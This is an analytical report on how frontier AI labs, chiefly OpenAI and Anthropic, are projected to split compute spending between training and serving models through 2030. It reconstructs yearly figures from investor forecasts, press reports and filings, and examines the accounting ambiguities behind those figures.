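# How frontier AI labs are projected to divide their computing budgets through 2030

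## What the computing budget pays for and how its division is counted

Frontier AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of their money goes on compute, the computing power they need to build models and run them for users. According to the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). This was its largest operating expense and equal to nearly half of its $11.6 billion revenue.

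A lab has to divide this budget between developing its next models and running its current ones. Labs have forecast for their investors how the division will change by 2030, and economists, research groups and industry analysts have made their own projections. The forecasters disagree partly because they expect different futures, and partly because they use different units and define "training", "inference" and even "spending" differently.

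### What a lab buys

Training a model means adjusting the many numbers inside it to improve its output. Labs first do this on huge collections of text and other data (pre-training) and then on narrower material that shapes how the model reasons and answers (post-training). The final training run produces the version a lab releases.

A lab pays for a good deal of computing before a model's final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list experiments at various scales, tests of ideas that may not work, models that are never released, and synthetic data, meaning training examples written by models instead of people. Research compute includes all of this and the final run. People who quote "the cost of training" a model often mean only the final run, which took a minority of research compute at each of the three companies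 Denain and Wu examined.

Inference is running a finished model to produce output. When the output goes to outside users, whether they pay or not, the lab is serving them. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) relies on press reports that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, including about $4.5 billion on paying users. Free users therefore accounted for somewhat under half of the spending.

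It is often hard to tell whether a given figure includes those free users. OpenAI's internal "compute margin", as Fortune (2025) described it, is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of running models for paying users only. Sevilla and colleagues also subtract the cost of running them for free users, so the gross margin they calculate is much lower. They suspect that OpenAI has recorded some of the cost of free users as sales and marketing, because press reports put sales and marketing costs at about $300 million for all of 2024 and about $2 billion for the first half of 2025, yet described the second figure as "nearly doubling" the 2024 total. These figures can be consistent only if they cover different costs.

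OpenAI's audited accounts, obtained by Zitron (*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, 2026), only partly solve the puzzle. They show $1.11 billion of sales and marketing in 2024, so the $300 million figure must have left something out. But of the $17.2 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025, only $527 million fell under sales and marketing, against $10.59 billion under research and development and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue. If most of the free serving is in the marketing line, then suppliers other than Microsoft provided most of it. Either way, it isn't safe to treat "cost of revenue" as serving and "research and development" as research compute, since the latter normally also includes researchers' pay. For Anthropic, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives only a single "compute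 and infrastructure" figure of $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, with no split between research and serving.

Some serving also happens on computers the lab doesn't control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to labs' models through their own cloud services. Anthropic pays for the computing behind these sales and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the computing. The research group Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting treatment, and estimates in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that the choice of treatment could change its figures for the two labs' compute by roughly 10–25%. One practical reason to leave such computing out of a study of budgets is that a lab may be unable to move it from serving to research.

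The remaining category is inference for the lab's own staff and AI agents. Engineers write code with the company's models, and agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) can run experiments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan for "closing the loop", with AI doing the work of improving AI. If that happens, internal inference could become a large item. It is hard to see in current spending data. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic and two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, lists only R&D compute, inference compute, staff and other. An agent that runs experiments belongs under research compute because it is helping to develop a model, but an employee's use of the same model to draft a contract is neither research nor serving customers.

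### Where training and inference overlap

In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of post-training, some of the chips' work is both training and inference. The lab gives the model a problem, such as a programming task, and the model generates many attempts at it. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This cycle repeats many times. While the model is generating attempts, the chips do the same kind of work as when a customer asks a question, which is why Denain and Wu call the method "inference-heavy".

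Those attempts count as inference if computing is sorted by what the chips are doing, and as training if it is sorted by purpose. A forecast that inference will take most AI computing can therefore be correct about a lab that still spends most of its budget on developing models. Synthetic data can also be counted either way, and the size of the difference depends on how much a lab generates. This report sorts computing by purpose, so the compute a lab uses to generate output for training a model is research compute. The training share is research compute divided by total compute spending, unless a source uses a narrower meaning.

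Even when the purpose of the compute is settled, the training share can vary widely with the accounting method. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 compute costs at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for "research". The research figure was amortised, meaning that the accounts spread the cost over several years. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years and so counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024. Nobody outside the company knows how OpenAI separates training from research. The training share is 52% if only the "training" line counts, 69% if research is included at its amortised cost, and 74% if research is included at Epoch AI's estimate.

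### Dollars, power, chips and FLOP

Forecasts use at least four units. Gigawatts of electric power and numbers of chips measure a lab's capacity at a given moment. Analysts often convert chip counts to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Dollars of expense and FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) measure what a lab uses over a period. If a lab doubles its capacity in December, its year-end gigawatts will include the whole increase, but that year's spending will reflect almost none of it.

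The conversions can work well. OpenAI disclosed about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from about 1.25 to 2.2 million, using the power draw of Nvidia's chips and the mix of chips Nvidia had been selling. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's cloud spending and the going price of chip rental, was close at 1.64 million.

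Anthropic's computing looks smaller relative to OpenAI's when measured by spending than by power. Its reported cloud spending in 2025 was $6.8 billion, about 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion, but its estimated power capacity at the end of the year was 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI offers several possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, it uses many cheaper chips designed by Amazon and Google, and some of those chips do less computing per watt. The power figure may also be unreliable because it comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors about a rival.

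The number of users a lab can serve also depends on more than the peak speed of its chips. Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anyone who projected serving capacity to grow at the same rate as compute capacity would have missed much of that growth.

Dollars and FLOP come apart for a more mechanical reason. Chips rarely run near their peak speed, and the fraction of the peak that a job achieves, its utilisation, depends on the job. Denain and Wu convert between the two units like this:

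cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A job of 10^25 FLOP takes about 11 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation on chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it costs $22 million. That utilisation is in the middle of the range Denain and Wu assume for pre-training. At 10%, which is plausible for reinforcement learning, the same job costs $56 million. The second figure is less certain because Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning in their text but 1–10% in their appendix.

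A lab's dollar shares will therefore differ from its FLOP shares whenever utilisation differs between activities. Suppose a hypothetical lab spends half its research dollars on a final run at 30% utilisation and half on experiments at 15%, on the same chips at the same price. The final run then performs two thirds of the research FLOP. Experiments tend to have lower utilisation, as Denain and Wu point out, because chips sit idle between runs and during debugging. It is less clear whether research or serving has the lower utilisation. Inference uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does, but research compute also includes a lot of inefficient work, so no general rule converts a training share in dollars into one in FLOP.

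### Expenses, commitments and other people's capital

"Spending" can also mean either expenses or commitments. Anthropic's $5.6 billion was an expense, the cost of the compute it used in one quarter. Forlini counts $542–567 billion of commitments in the same prospectus. About $417 billion of this is for deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and last one to 20 years, and the rest is for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Mowshowitz read the same prospectus and put its commitments at roughly $800 billion. Forlini separately lists $125.2 billion of data centre lease payments and up to $120.5 billion of deals with SpaceX. Adding these would close most of the gap, though Mowshowitz may have reached the figure another way.

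A week later Anthropic amended the filing. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that the company now expected to spend more than $895 billion, most of it on infrastructure, with about $448 billion of the total to be spent before the end of 2030. So only about half of the total falls within the period that most projections cover. Spread evenly from October 2026, that half would come to around $26 billion a quarter, nearly five times the expense of spring 2026.

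These totals don't show how much will go to training, because a lab commits to buying capacity first and decides later what to run on it. The lab must still pay for that capacity, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that this would squeeze Anthropic's margins if customer demand slowed. In principle, a lab facing slower demand could use its unsold serving capacity for research, which would raise the training share.

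Labs rent most of their compute, so a cloud company or its lenders usually pay for the data centres and chips at the start, and the lab pays them back over years. According to Epoch AI, institutional investors lend the money for Anthropic's build-out upfront against the lab's promise of long-term payments, while suppliers such as Broadcom and Google take on part of the risk. Adding a cloud company's capital spending to a lab's rental bill would count the same chips twice.

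Outside financing also explains how a lab's spending plans can grow while its cash burn (cash paid out minus cash taken in) shrinks. In February 2026, OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion for "compute" by 2030. In July, it gave them a figure of about $856 billion for "computing power and infrastructure". Between May and July, its projected cash burn for 2026–2030 fell from about $305 billion to $278 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, attributes the rise in planned spending alongside the fall in cash burn to partners who finance much of the construction, but warns that the two compute figures may not cover the same categories.

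### How a falling share can go with rising training budgets

Once the unit, the period and the categories are fixed, one identity connects the division of the budget to its size:

training spending = total budget × training share

Spending on training grows even as its share of the budget shrinks, as long as the total budget grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks. The following invented example uses arbitrary units of money and covers five years.

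| | Start | End | Factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 10 | 100 | 10 | +58% |
| Training share | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | −13% |
| Training spending | 6 | 30 | 5 | +38% |
| Everything else | 4 | 70 | 17.5 | +77% |

If a lab's budget grows tenfold, from 10 to 100, while the training share halves from 60% to 30%, training spending still rises fivefold, from 6 to 30. It would fall below its starting level only if the share dropped below 6%. If the budget only doubled, to 20, the same fall in the share would leave training spending flat at 6.

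Yearly rates multiply in the same way. If a lab's total budget grows 58% a year and its training share falls 13% a year, training spending grows about 37% a year, because 1.58 × 0.87 is about 1.37. (Subtracting 13 from 58 gives 45, which is too high.) At that rate of total growth, the training share can fall each year by up to about 37% of its previous level before training spending declines. A forecast of the share is therefore of little use for predicting training budgets without a forecast of the total, which is harder to make because the total depends on revenue and on what investors will finance.

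The identity holds in any unit, but dollars and FLOP give different results. If computing gets cheaper, a training budget that stays flat in dollars buys more FLOP every year. A larger research budget also doesn't necessarily mean a larger final training run, because the lab may spend the extra money on experiments.

The remaining questions for the projections are whether serving users will take most of the labs' compute budgets by 2030, whether training budgets will keep growing even if their share falls, and how large a single training run could become.

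## OpenAI's forecasts to investors

OpenAI is a private company and doesn't publish its financial forecasts. They are known through reporters at The Information, the Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times and CNBC, who saw investor documents or spoke to people familiar with them. Other outlets summarised those reports, and a few changed the meaning. Only the early 2026 forecasts have come out in enough detail to estimate how OpenAI expected to divide its compute between training and serving models.

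### How the totals grew

In early 2025, OpenAI expected to burn about $34 billion between 2025 and 2029. By September it had raised that forecast to $115 billion, according to The Information. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025) lists some of the costs behind the increase. OpenAI planned to spend more than $9 billion on training in 2025, about $2 billion more than it had budgeted, and perhaps $19 billion in 2026. It also planned to put nearly $100 billion into its own data centres and custom chips by 2030, so that it would depend less on cloud companies. It expected revenue of about $200 billion in 2030.

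OpenAI then signed a series of very large computing deals. In *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*, Smith (2025) put the company's commitments at up to $1.4 trillion over eight years and noted that the forecasts predated the latest deals. In February 2026, OpenAI gave investors a figure of $600 billion, which a Reuters report carried by CGTN describes as total compute spending through 2030. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030* credits the story to CNBC. The $600 billion figure is smaller partly because it covers a shorter period, since eight years from late 2025 runs to 2033.

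At about the same time, The Information reported that OpenAI had forecast spending $665 billion on running and training its AI through 2030. OpenAI had also raised its revenue forecast for the next five years by about 27%.

OpenAI's compute projection rose to $750 billion in July 2026, according to Hess (2026), *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. Now Finance's *AI丨OpenAI算力開支目標飆升至7500億美元* attributes that figure to the Wall Street Journal. A presentation from the same month, which the Financial Times described in September, had a higher figure. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030* reports projections of $856 billion for computing power and infrastructure by the end of 2030, $840 billion of cumulative revenue, and annual revenue rising from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030.

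OpenAI's latest revised forecast covers only two years. The company now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It also expects revenue to triple from $35 billion to about $105 billion (Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, 2026).

| Date of forecast | Period | Category | Amount | Source |
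|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 2025–2029 | Cash burn (sum of yearly figures) | about $34bn | The Decoder |
| September 2025 | 2025–2029 | Cash burn | $115bn | The Information |
| February 2026 | Through 2030 | Compute | about $600bn | CGTN |
| February 2026 | Through 2030 | Running and training AI | $665bn | The Information |
| May 2026 | 2026–2030 | Negative free cash flow | about $305bn | Stan |
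| July 2026 | Through 2030 | Compute | $750bn | Hess |
| July 2026 presentation | 2026–2030 | Computing power and infrastructure | about $856bn | Milwaukee Sun |
| July 2026 presentation | 2026–2030 | Negative free cash flow | $278bn | Milwaukee Sun |
| July 2026 presentation | 2030 only | Revenue | $350bn | Milwaukee Sun |
| December 2026 | 2026 and 2027 | Cash burn | $45bn and $40bn | Dina |

### Where the categories differ

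Cash burn causes the most trouble. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* opens with a list of key points, and the first one gives OpenAI's cumulative cash burn by 2030 as $665 billion. This is a mistake. The $665 billion is what OpenAI expected to pay for training and running its models, and it expected revenue to cover most of that. The body of the same article gets this right and also reprints the yearly cash flows from three successive forecasts, in billions of dollars:

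| Year | Early 2025 | September 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | −7 | −9 | −8 |
| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 |
| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 |
| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 |
| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 |
| Sum | +7 | −78 | −187 |

The February column adds up to a burn of $187 billion, well under a third of $665 billion. That is $109 billion more than the September column's total, an increase that matches the headline's $111 billion apart from rounding.

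Other reports confuse cash burn with spending in smaller ways. *OpenAI says spending to rise to $115 billion through 2029* (Wong, 2025) called the $115 billion "spending" and reported that OpenAI could spend more than $8 billion in 2025. But Smith put total spending for that year at roughly $22 billion, against $13 billion of sales, so the $8 billion must be the shortfall. Reuters made the same mistake in February, when it said OpenAI "spent" $8 billion in 2025. Operating losses also differ from cash burn, because they include pay in shares, which uses no cash. The 2025 documents that Smith describes projected an operating loss of about $74 billion for 2028, while the cash burn forecast for that year was $47 billion.

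The September 2025 forecast also contained a figure of $150 billion, which is best read as the approximate total cost of inference from 2025 to 2030. Two outlets describe it differently. Wong reports total computing costs of more than $150 billion over those six years, while The Decoder reports inference costs that "could top $150B by 2030", which could be mistaken for a yearly amount. The figure can't be yearly, because inference would then take up three quarters of the $200 billion revenue forecast for 2030, and OpenAI was aiming for a gross margin of 70% by 2029. It also can't cover all computing, because a 70% margin still implies direct costs of about $100 billion for 2029 and 2030 alone. That would leave less than $50 billion for all other computing over the six years, including the $28 billion of training planned for 2025 and 2026.

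The two totals from February 2026 are closer together, but it is less clear why they differ. The $665 billion may include 2025, but OpenAI's cloud bill that year was about $16 billion, which would explain only a quarter of the $65 billion gap. The rest could be due to rounding, or OpenAI could have given a cautious figure to the public and a fuller one in the documents.

For July, the $106 billion gap between $750 billion and $856 billion might be "infrastructure", since it is close to the nearly $100 billion that OpenAI had planned in 2025 for its own data centres and chips. This may be a coincidence, and there is some doubt about what the $750 billion covers. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026) describes it as the total cost of OpenAI's compute agreements through 2030, which could leave out computing the company had not yet contracted for.

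The $856 billion and $665 billion look more comparable as shares of the money OpenAI expects to pay out, which is roughly revenue plus cash burn. In the July forecast, this is $840 billion plus $278 billion, or $1,118 billion, and computing makes up 77% of it. For February, cumulative revenue has to be estimated. The September 2025 forecast had $535 billion for 2026–2030, and increasing that by 27% gives about $680 billion. Adding the $179 billion burn for the same five years gives $859 billion, and $665 billion is again 77% of the total. If the July computing figure had included a large new category, its share would probably have risen.

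Planned compute and planned cash burn both rose between February and July, assuming that "cash burn" and "negative free cash flow" mean the same thing here. In February's yearly figures, the burn for 2026–2030 was only $179 billion. Stan's comparison showed spending rising while burn fell because it used February and July for the compute target, but May and July for cash burn. Partners who finance data centres may still carry part of the cost, but OpenAI's own revenue and burn would be enough to pay the whole $856 billion.

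### Reconstructing the yearly split

The Decoder's account of the February forecast puts training costs at nearly $440 billion through 2030, with $32 billion in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027. In documents that the Wall Street Journal saw, OpenAI projected spending $121 billion on computing power for AI research in 2028. Briefly's *OpenAI doesn't expect to be profitable until at least 2030*, an extract from a Fast Company article about those documents, adds that OpenAI expected slightly higher costs in 2029 and less than "$100 million" in 2030, which must be a slip for $100 billion. Reportify's *OpenAI doesn’t expect to be profitable until at least 2030* (2026) dates the Fast Company article to early April, just after OpenAI had opened its books for a funding round.

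The press accounts stop short of a full yearly split, so the following is a reconstruction. It begins with the totals:

training share through 2030 = 440 ÷ 665 ≈ 66%

That leaves about $225 billion for running the models. Taking away the three known years of training gives what remains for the last two:

440 − (32 + 65 + 121) = 222

The Fast Company extract points to a peak in 2029 and a fall in 2030, rather than an even $111 billion a year. If "slightly higher" than the $121 billion of 2028 means $124 billion in 2029, then $98 billion of the $222 billion remains for 2030, which is consistent with the extract's fall to below $100 billion. This match suggests that one newsroom's "training" and another's "computing power for AI research" are the same line in OpenAI's accounts, and that this line covers all research compute, not only final training runs.

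On these numbers, training spending doubles in 2027 and nearly doubles again in 2028. It then grows by about 2% in 2029 and falls by about a fifth in 2030.

The serving side needs more guesswork. Sacra's *OpenAI*, a profile by a company that researches private firms, puts inference costs at $8.4 billion in 2025 and projects $14.1 billion for 2026. After that, the only guide is the gross margin, the part of revenue left after direct costs. OpenAI expected margins between 52% and 67% in the coming years, according to The Decoder. The 2026 inference projection fits the bottom of the range, because 48% of the $30 billion revenue forecast is $14.4 billion. If margins then improve towards the top of the range, the direct costs in 2030 come to

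280 × (1 − 0.67) ≈ 92

with revenue of $280 billion. (Reports of the 2030 revenue forecast vary from $275 billion to $284 billion, which moves the answer by less than $2 billion either way.)

The cumulative totals support the choice of 67%. If OpenAI expected about $680 billion of revenue over the five years and $225 billion of costs for running its models, those costs would be 33% of revenue, leaving an average margin of 67%. A margin of 52% throughout would raise running costs to about $326 billion and the total for training and running to $766 billion. The 2026 margin is well below 67%, so either later margins must be slightly above 67% or some of the inputs are off by a few billion dollars.

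Here is the whole reconstruction, in billions of dollars:

| | Revenue | Training | Serving | Training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 32 | 14 | 69% |
| 2027 | 62 | 65 | 20–30 | 69–76% |
| 2028 and 2029 together | about 300 | 245 | 89–98 | 71–73% |
| 2030 | 280 | 98 | 92 | 52% |
| Five years | about 680 | 440 | 225 | 66% |

The 2027 range comes from the low and high ends of the margin forecast, and the serving figure for 2028 and 2029 is the remainder of the $225 billion.

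Training's share of compute is forecast to stay at around 70% or a little above through 2029, then drop by about 20 points in 2030. That leaves serving only slightly smaller than training in the final year of the forecast. The share drops because revenue, and serving with it, continues to grow fast while research compute shrinks.

OpenAI's training budget would still be about three times as large in 2030 as in 2026, because the combined budget would grow about fourfold, from $46 billion to $190 billion, more than offsetting the fall in training's share. But nearly all of that growth would come by 2028. OpenAI was planning for training spending to double each year for two years and then plateau, so the average growth rate of about 32% a year from 2026 to 2030 is misleading.

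### What could upset the estimate

The 2030 share is sensitive to a few accounting questions. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Training in 2030 ($bn) | Serving in 2030 ($bn) | Training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction above | 98 | 92 | 52% |
| Training spread evenly over 2029 and 2030 | 111 | 92 | 55% |
| The $440bn includes 2025 | 89 | 92 | 49% |
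| Gross margin of 52% in 2030 | 98 | 134 | 42% |
| Gross margin leaves out free users | 98 | 170 | 37% |
| Gross margin includes Microsoft's revenue share | 98 | 36 | 73% |

Whether the total includes 2025 makes little difference to the 2030 share. OpenAI had planned to spend a little over $9 billion on training in 2025, and subtracting $9 billion from the remainder changes the 2030 share by about 3 percentage points.

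Free users could matter much more, because OpenAI's internal "compute margin" excludes the cost of serving them. If the forecast margins also exclude it, the $92 billion would cover only paying users, who accounted for about $4.5 billion of the $8.4 billion inference bill in 2025. With the same proportions in 2030, serving all users would cost about $170 billion and the training share would drop to 37%.

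The 2025 figures give a reason to doubt this. OpenAI's adjusted gross margin that year was 33% on revenue of $13.1 billion, which implies direct costs of about $8.8 billion. That is slightly more than its total inference cost and almost double the cost of serving paying users, so the adjusted margin already seems to include the cost of serving free users. OpenAI may have changed its definitions for later years. It also plans to show ads to free users, and once it does, the cost of serving them becomes a direct cost of earning ad revenue.

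The gross margin could also reflect costs unrelated to computing. The largest candidate is the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft. Sacra reports that a deal in May 2026 capped these payments at $38 billion through 2030, down from a projected total of about $135 billion. The earlier projection is about a fifth of the revenue OpenAI was forecasting in February. If OpenAI subtracted that fifth when calculating its margins, the payments would account for $56 billion of the $92 billion in 2030, leaving $36 billion for serving.

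The adjusted margin probably excluded Microsoft's share of revenue. In the 2025 figures, inference accounts for all but about $0.4 billion of the $8.8 billion in direct costs, whereas Microsoft's share, a fifth of revenue, would have been $2.6 billion. Smaller non-compute costs are harder to rule out. OpenAI expected $15 billion of revenue from hardware and other new products in 2030, and the cost of manufacturing a device would reduce the gross margin without being compute.

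Of the remaining cases, the low-margin one deserves the most attention. OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, against a target of 46%, because demand exceeded expectations and the company had to buy expensive capacity at short notice. Even the lowest 2030 margin in the forecast range would be far higher than any OpenAI has achieved. At that margin, serving would be the larger part of the budget.

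### The July and December revisions

Several summaries of the Financial Times story about the July presentation, including Eastmoney's *OpenAI算了笔惊人的账* (2026), do not divide the $856 billion between training and serving. If February's margins still applied, serving would cost roughly $277 billion on $840 billion of revenue at a 67% margin, or $403 billion at a 52% margin. The remaining 68% or 53% of the $856 billion would be upper limits for the training share, because "infrastructure" may include data centres and chips that will also serve users.

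February's margins may well have been out of date by the summer. According to Eastmoney, OpenAI had cut its prices sharply to win customers from Anthropic and fend off cheaper Chinese models. Unless the cost of serving falls as fast as prices, the margin shrinks and serving takes up a larger share of any given revenue forecast.

The December numbers contain no split either, but the forecasts for individual years have changed quickly since February. OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, 80% more than the $25 billion it forecast in February, and $40 billion in 2027, down from $57 billion. The total for the two years has barely changed, rising from $82 billion to $85 billion. Expected revenue has changed far more, with the 2027 forecast rising from around $62 billion to $105 billion.

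Revenue plus cash burn, again a rough measure of total spending, rises from $55 billion to $80 billion for 2026 and from $119 billion to $145 billion for 2027. 杨 attributes the high cash burn mainly to computing contracts and hardware development. How much of the additional computing is for research is unknown, and the extra revenue could shift the split toward serving. If OpenAI earns $105 billion in 2027, serving at February's margins would cost it $35–50 billion, rather than $20–30 billion. To keep training's share at around 70%, OpenAI would then have to spend between $80 billion and $118 billion on training that year, compared with $65 billion in the February forecast.

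### What OpenAI's executives have said

OpenAI's executives have said much more in public about the size of the company's computing budget than about how it is divided. In November 2025, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that having too little computing power was a bigger and likelier risk for the company than having too much. Chief financial officer Sarah Friar said in the same month that OpenAI had healthy margins and could break even if it wanted to. Smith reports both remarks, and neither is a forecast that serving will outgrow training. Friar's remark implies that a good deal of the spending is optional, which makes sense if most of it goes to developing future models, because a company can postpone a training run more easily than it can stop serving paying customers.

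An OpenAI spokesman came closest to describing the split when he told the Wall Street Journal that "every dollar we invest in AI infrastructure" goes to serving the people and businesses who use ChatGPT. This is hard to reconcile with the investor documents, since training makes up about two thirds of the computing bill in the February forecast. The spokesman may have meant that research also benefits users eventually, which is defensible but doesn't explain how OpenAI divides its chips.

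According to Sevilla and colleagues, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have both argued that each model earns enough to cover its own development, and that the company loses money because it is already paying for a bigger successor. If so, the losses will continue until training costs stop growing so quickly and revenue catches up. The forecast plateau in research compute after 2028, followed by positive cash flow in 2030, is what one would expect from someone who holds this view and has to tell investors when the company will make money.

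### Why the forecasts may lean one way

OpenAI showed these forecasts to investors it hoped to raise money from. When it circulated the February forecast, it was negotiating a funding round of more than $100 billion. By the time the July presentation became public, the company was in talks about another round, and Eastmoney describes it as trying to persuade investors to fund its computing plans. OpenAI also published a post about how its compute and revenue had grown together, which Tom's Hardware said a cynical reader could see as a way to calm investors.

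The yearly cash flows give a more specific reason for caution. Between early 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI raised its forecast of combined cash burn for 2027 to 2029 from $19 billion to $90 billion and then to $193 billion. Yet its forecast for 2030 hardly changed, with positive cash flow of $41 billion, then $38 billion, then $39 billion. Higher revenue may have offset higher costs by 2030 each time, but the same pattern would also appear if someone started from the 2030 cash flow that investors needed to see and adjusted the distant years to produce it.

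Research compute is easy to adjust. The February forecast requires cash flow to improve by $90 billion between 2029 and 2030, and in the reconstruction, lower training spending accounts for about $26 billion of that. But OpenAI has been raising its nearer-term estimates, and its training forecast for 2026 rose from $19 billion to $32 billion within about five months. If later years follow the same pattern, the forecast plateau after 2028 will prove too low.

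This doesn't settle which way the training share is biased. A company that wants to look profitable has a reason to underestimate both research spending, which would make the 2030 share too low, and serving costs, which would make it too high. The total for compute could also be biased in either direction, depending on the audience. Investors who are buying shares like to see spending under control. But Stan notes that OpenAI prepared the July presentation for a computing deal, and a supplier deciding whether to build data centres for OpenAI would like to see a large computing budget.

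Revenue is the least reliable part of the forecasts. Martin Peers, in a column for The Information, suggested that OpenAI stop giving investors long-range revenue forecasts, and quoted the sceptical investor Jim Chanos, who suggested they were "just guesses". Peers's main example was advertising. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and forecast that they would bring in $2.4 billion that year, $11 billion in 2027 and $102 billion in 2030, more than a third of all the revenue it expected in 2030.

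Advertising affects the split between training and serving because the cost of serving free users doesn't depend on how well the advertisements sell. When a business customer leaves, OpenAI loses the revenue but also stops paying for that customer's computing. If advertising brings in half of what OpenAI hopes, 2030 revenue would be about $51 billion lower, and OpenAI would still have to serve the same free users or limit what they can do. If investors didn't cover the shortfall and OpenAI cut research by the same amount, it would have $47 billion for training and $92 billion for serving, so training would get about a third of the total.

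## Anthropic's forecasts and what other labs disclose

Less is known about Anthropic's forecasts than about OpenAI's, and growth in 2026 has already made Anthropic's obsolete. But Anthropic has published recent accounts because it plans to list its shares. Readers can use these accounts to check whether OpenAI's plan to spend about two thirds of its compute budget on training is typical.

### The plans made in 2025

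OpenAI projected spending about $235 billion on training and running its models through 2028, according to The Information. Anthropic's optimistic forecast was less than a third of that, and its spending would grow more slowly in the later years. Anthropic also expected to break even before OpenAI, which did not expect positive cash flow until 2030.

The $235 billion must come from OpenAI's 2025 forecasts. In the February 2026 forecast, training was projected to cost $218 billion for 2026–2028, which would leave only $17 billion of the $235 billion for three years of serving. The period the $235 billion covers therefore probably begins in 2025.

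Anthropic's projected compute spending, at less than a third of OpenAI's for the whole period, is roughly in line with its revenue, which was about a third of OpenAI's in 2025 ($4.5 billion against $13.1 billion). But its cloud bill that year was 42% of OpenAI's, so Anthropic must have been planning slower growth in compute than OpenAI, even though the two companies projected similar revenue growth. Anthropic's compute spending had already fallen sharply relative to its revenue. Aigazine reports that the company expected server spending to drop from around 600% of revenue in 2024 to roughly 140% in 2025.

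Epoch AI divides Anthropic's compute spending for one year, 2025, into $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for inference, a training share of 60%. The training figure is what Anthropic had spent, according to The Information. Epoch AI derived the inference figure from a 40% gross margin and the $4.5 billion of revenue in Anthropic's optimistic case. Using the optimistic case matters little for 2025, because the forecast dates from December, when the year was almost over. For 2026–2028, the optimistic and base cases could differ widely. Higher revenue requires more inference, so the base case probably included even less compute than the optimistic one.

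### How 2026 overtook the plans

Epoch AI says Anthropic had expected its revenue growth to slow in 2026. Instead, its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026 the company took in $33.2 billion, more than seven times its revenue for all of 2025.

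Compute spending followed. The first-quarter figures below are the published half-year totals minus the second quarter, and all amounts are in billions of dollars.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | 3.3 | 71% |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 5.6 | 48% |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 9.9 | 58% |

The nine-month total of $18.8 billion is almost three times what Anthropic spent in all of 2025. Even if its spending stayed at the third-quarter level, Anthropic would use up the $78 billion by early 2028. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You compares the third-quarter rate of nearly $40 billion a year with $433 million in 2023, and puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. Anthropic's growth has been uneven, though. Its reported cloud spending rose only 2.7-fold, from $2.5 billion in 2024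 to $6.8 billion in 2025.

Anthropic also paid more in the third quarter because it bought compute late. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* reports that the $9.9 billion included $5 billion of short-term commitments, at prices well above those in multi-year contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, blames these purchases for turning a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter into a loss. The arithmetic supports this, since Anthropic would have spent about $1.7 billion less and remained in profit if compute had stayed at 48% of revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, points out that revenue growth had slowed as well. Revenue rose by 46% in the third quarter, after growing about two and a half times in the second.

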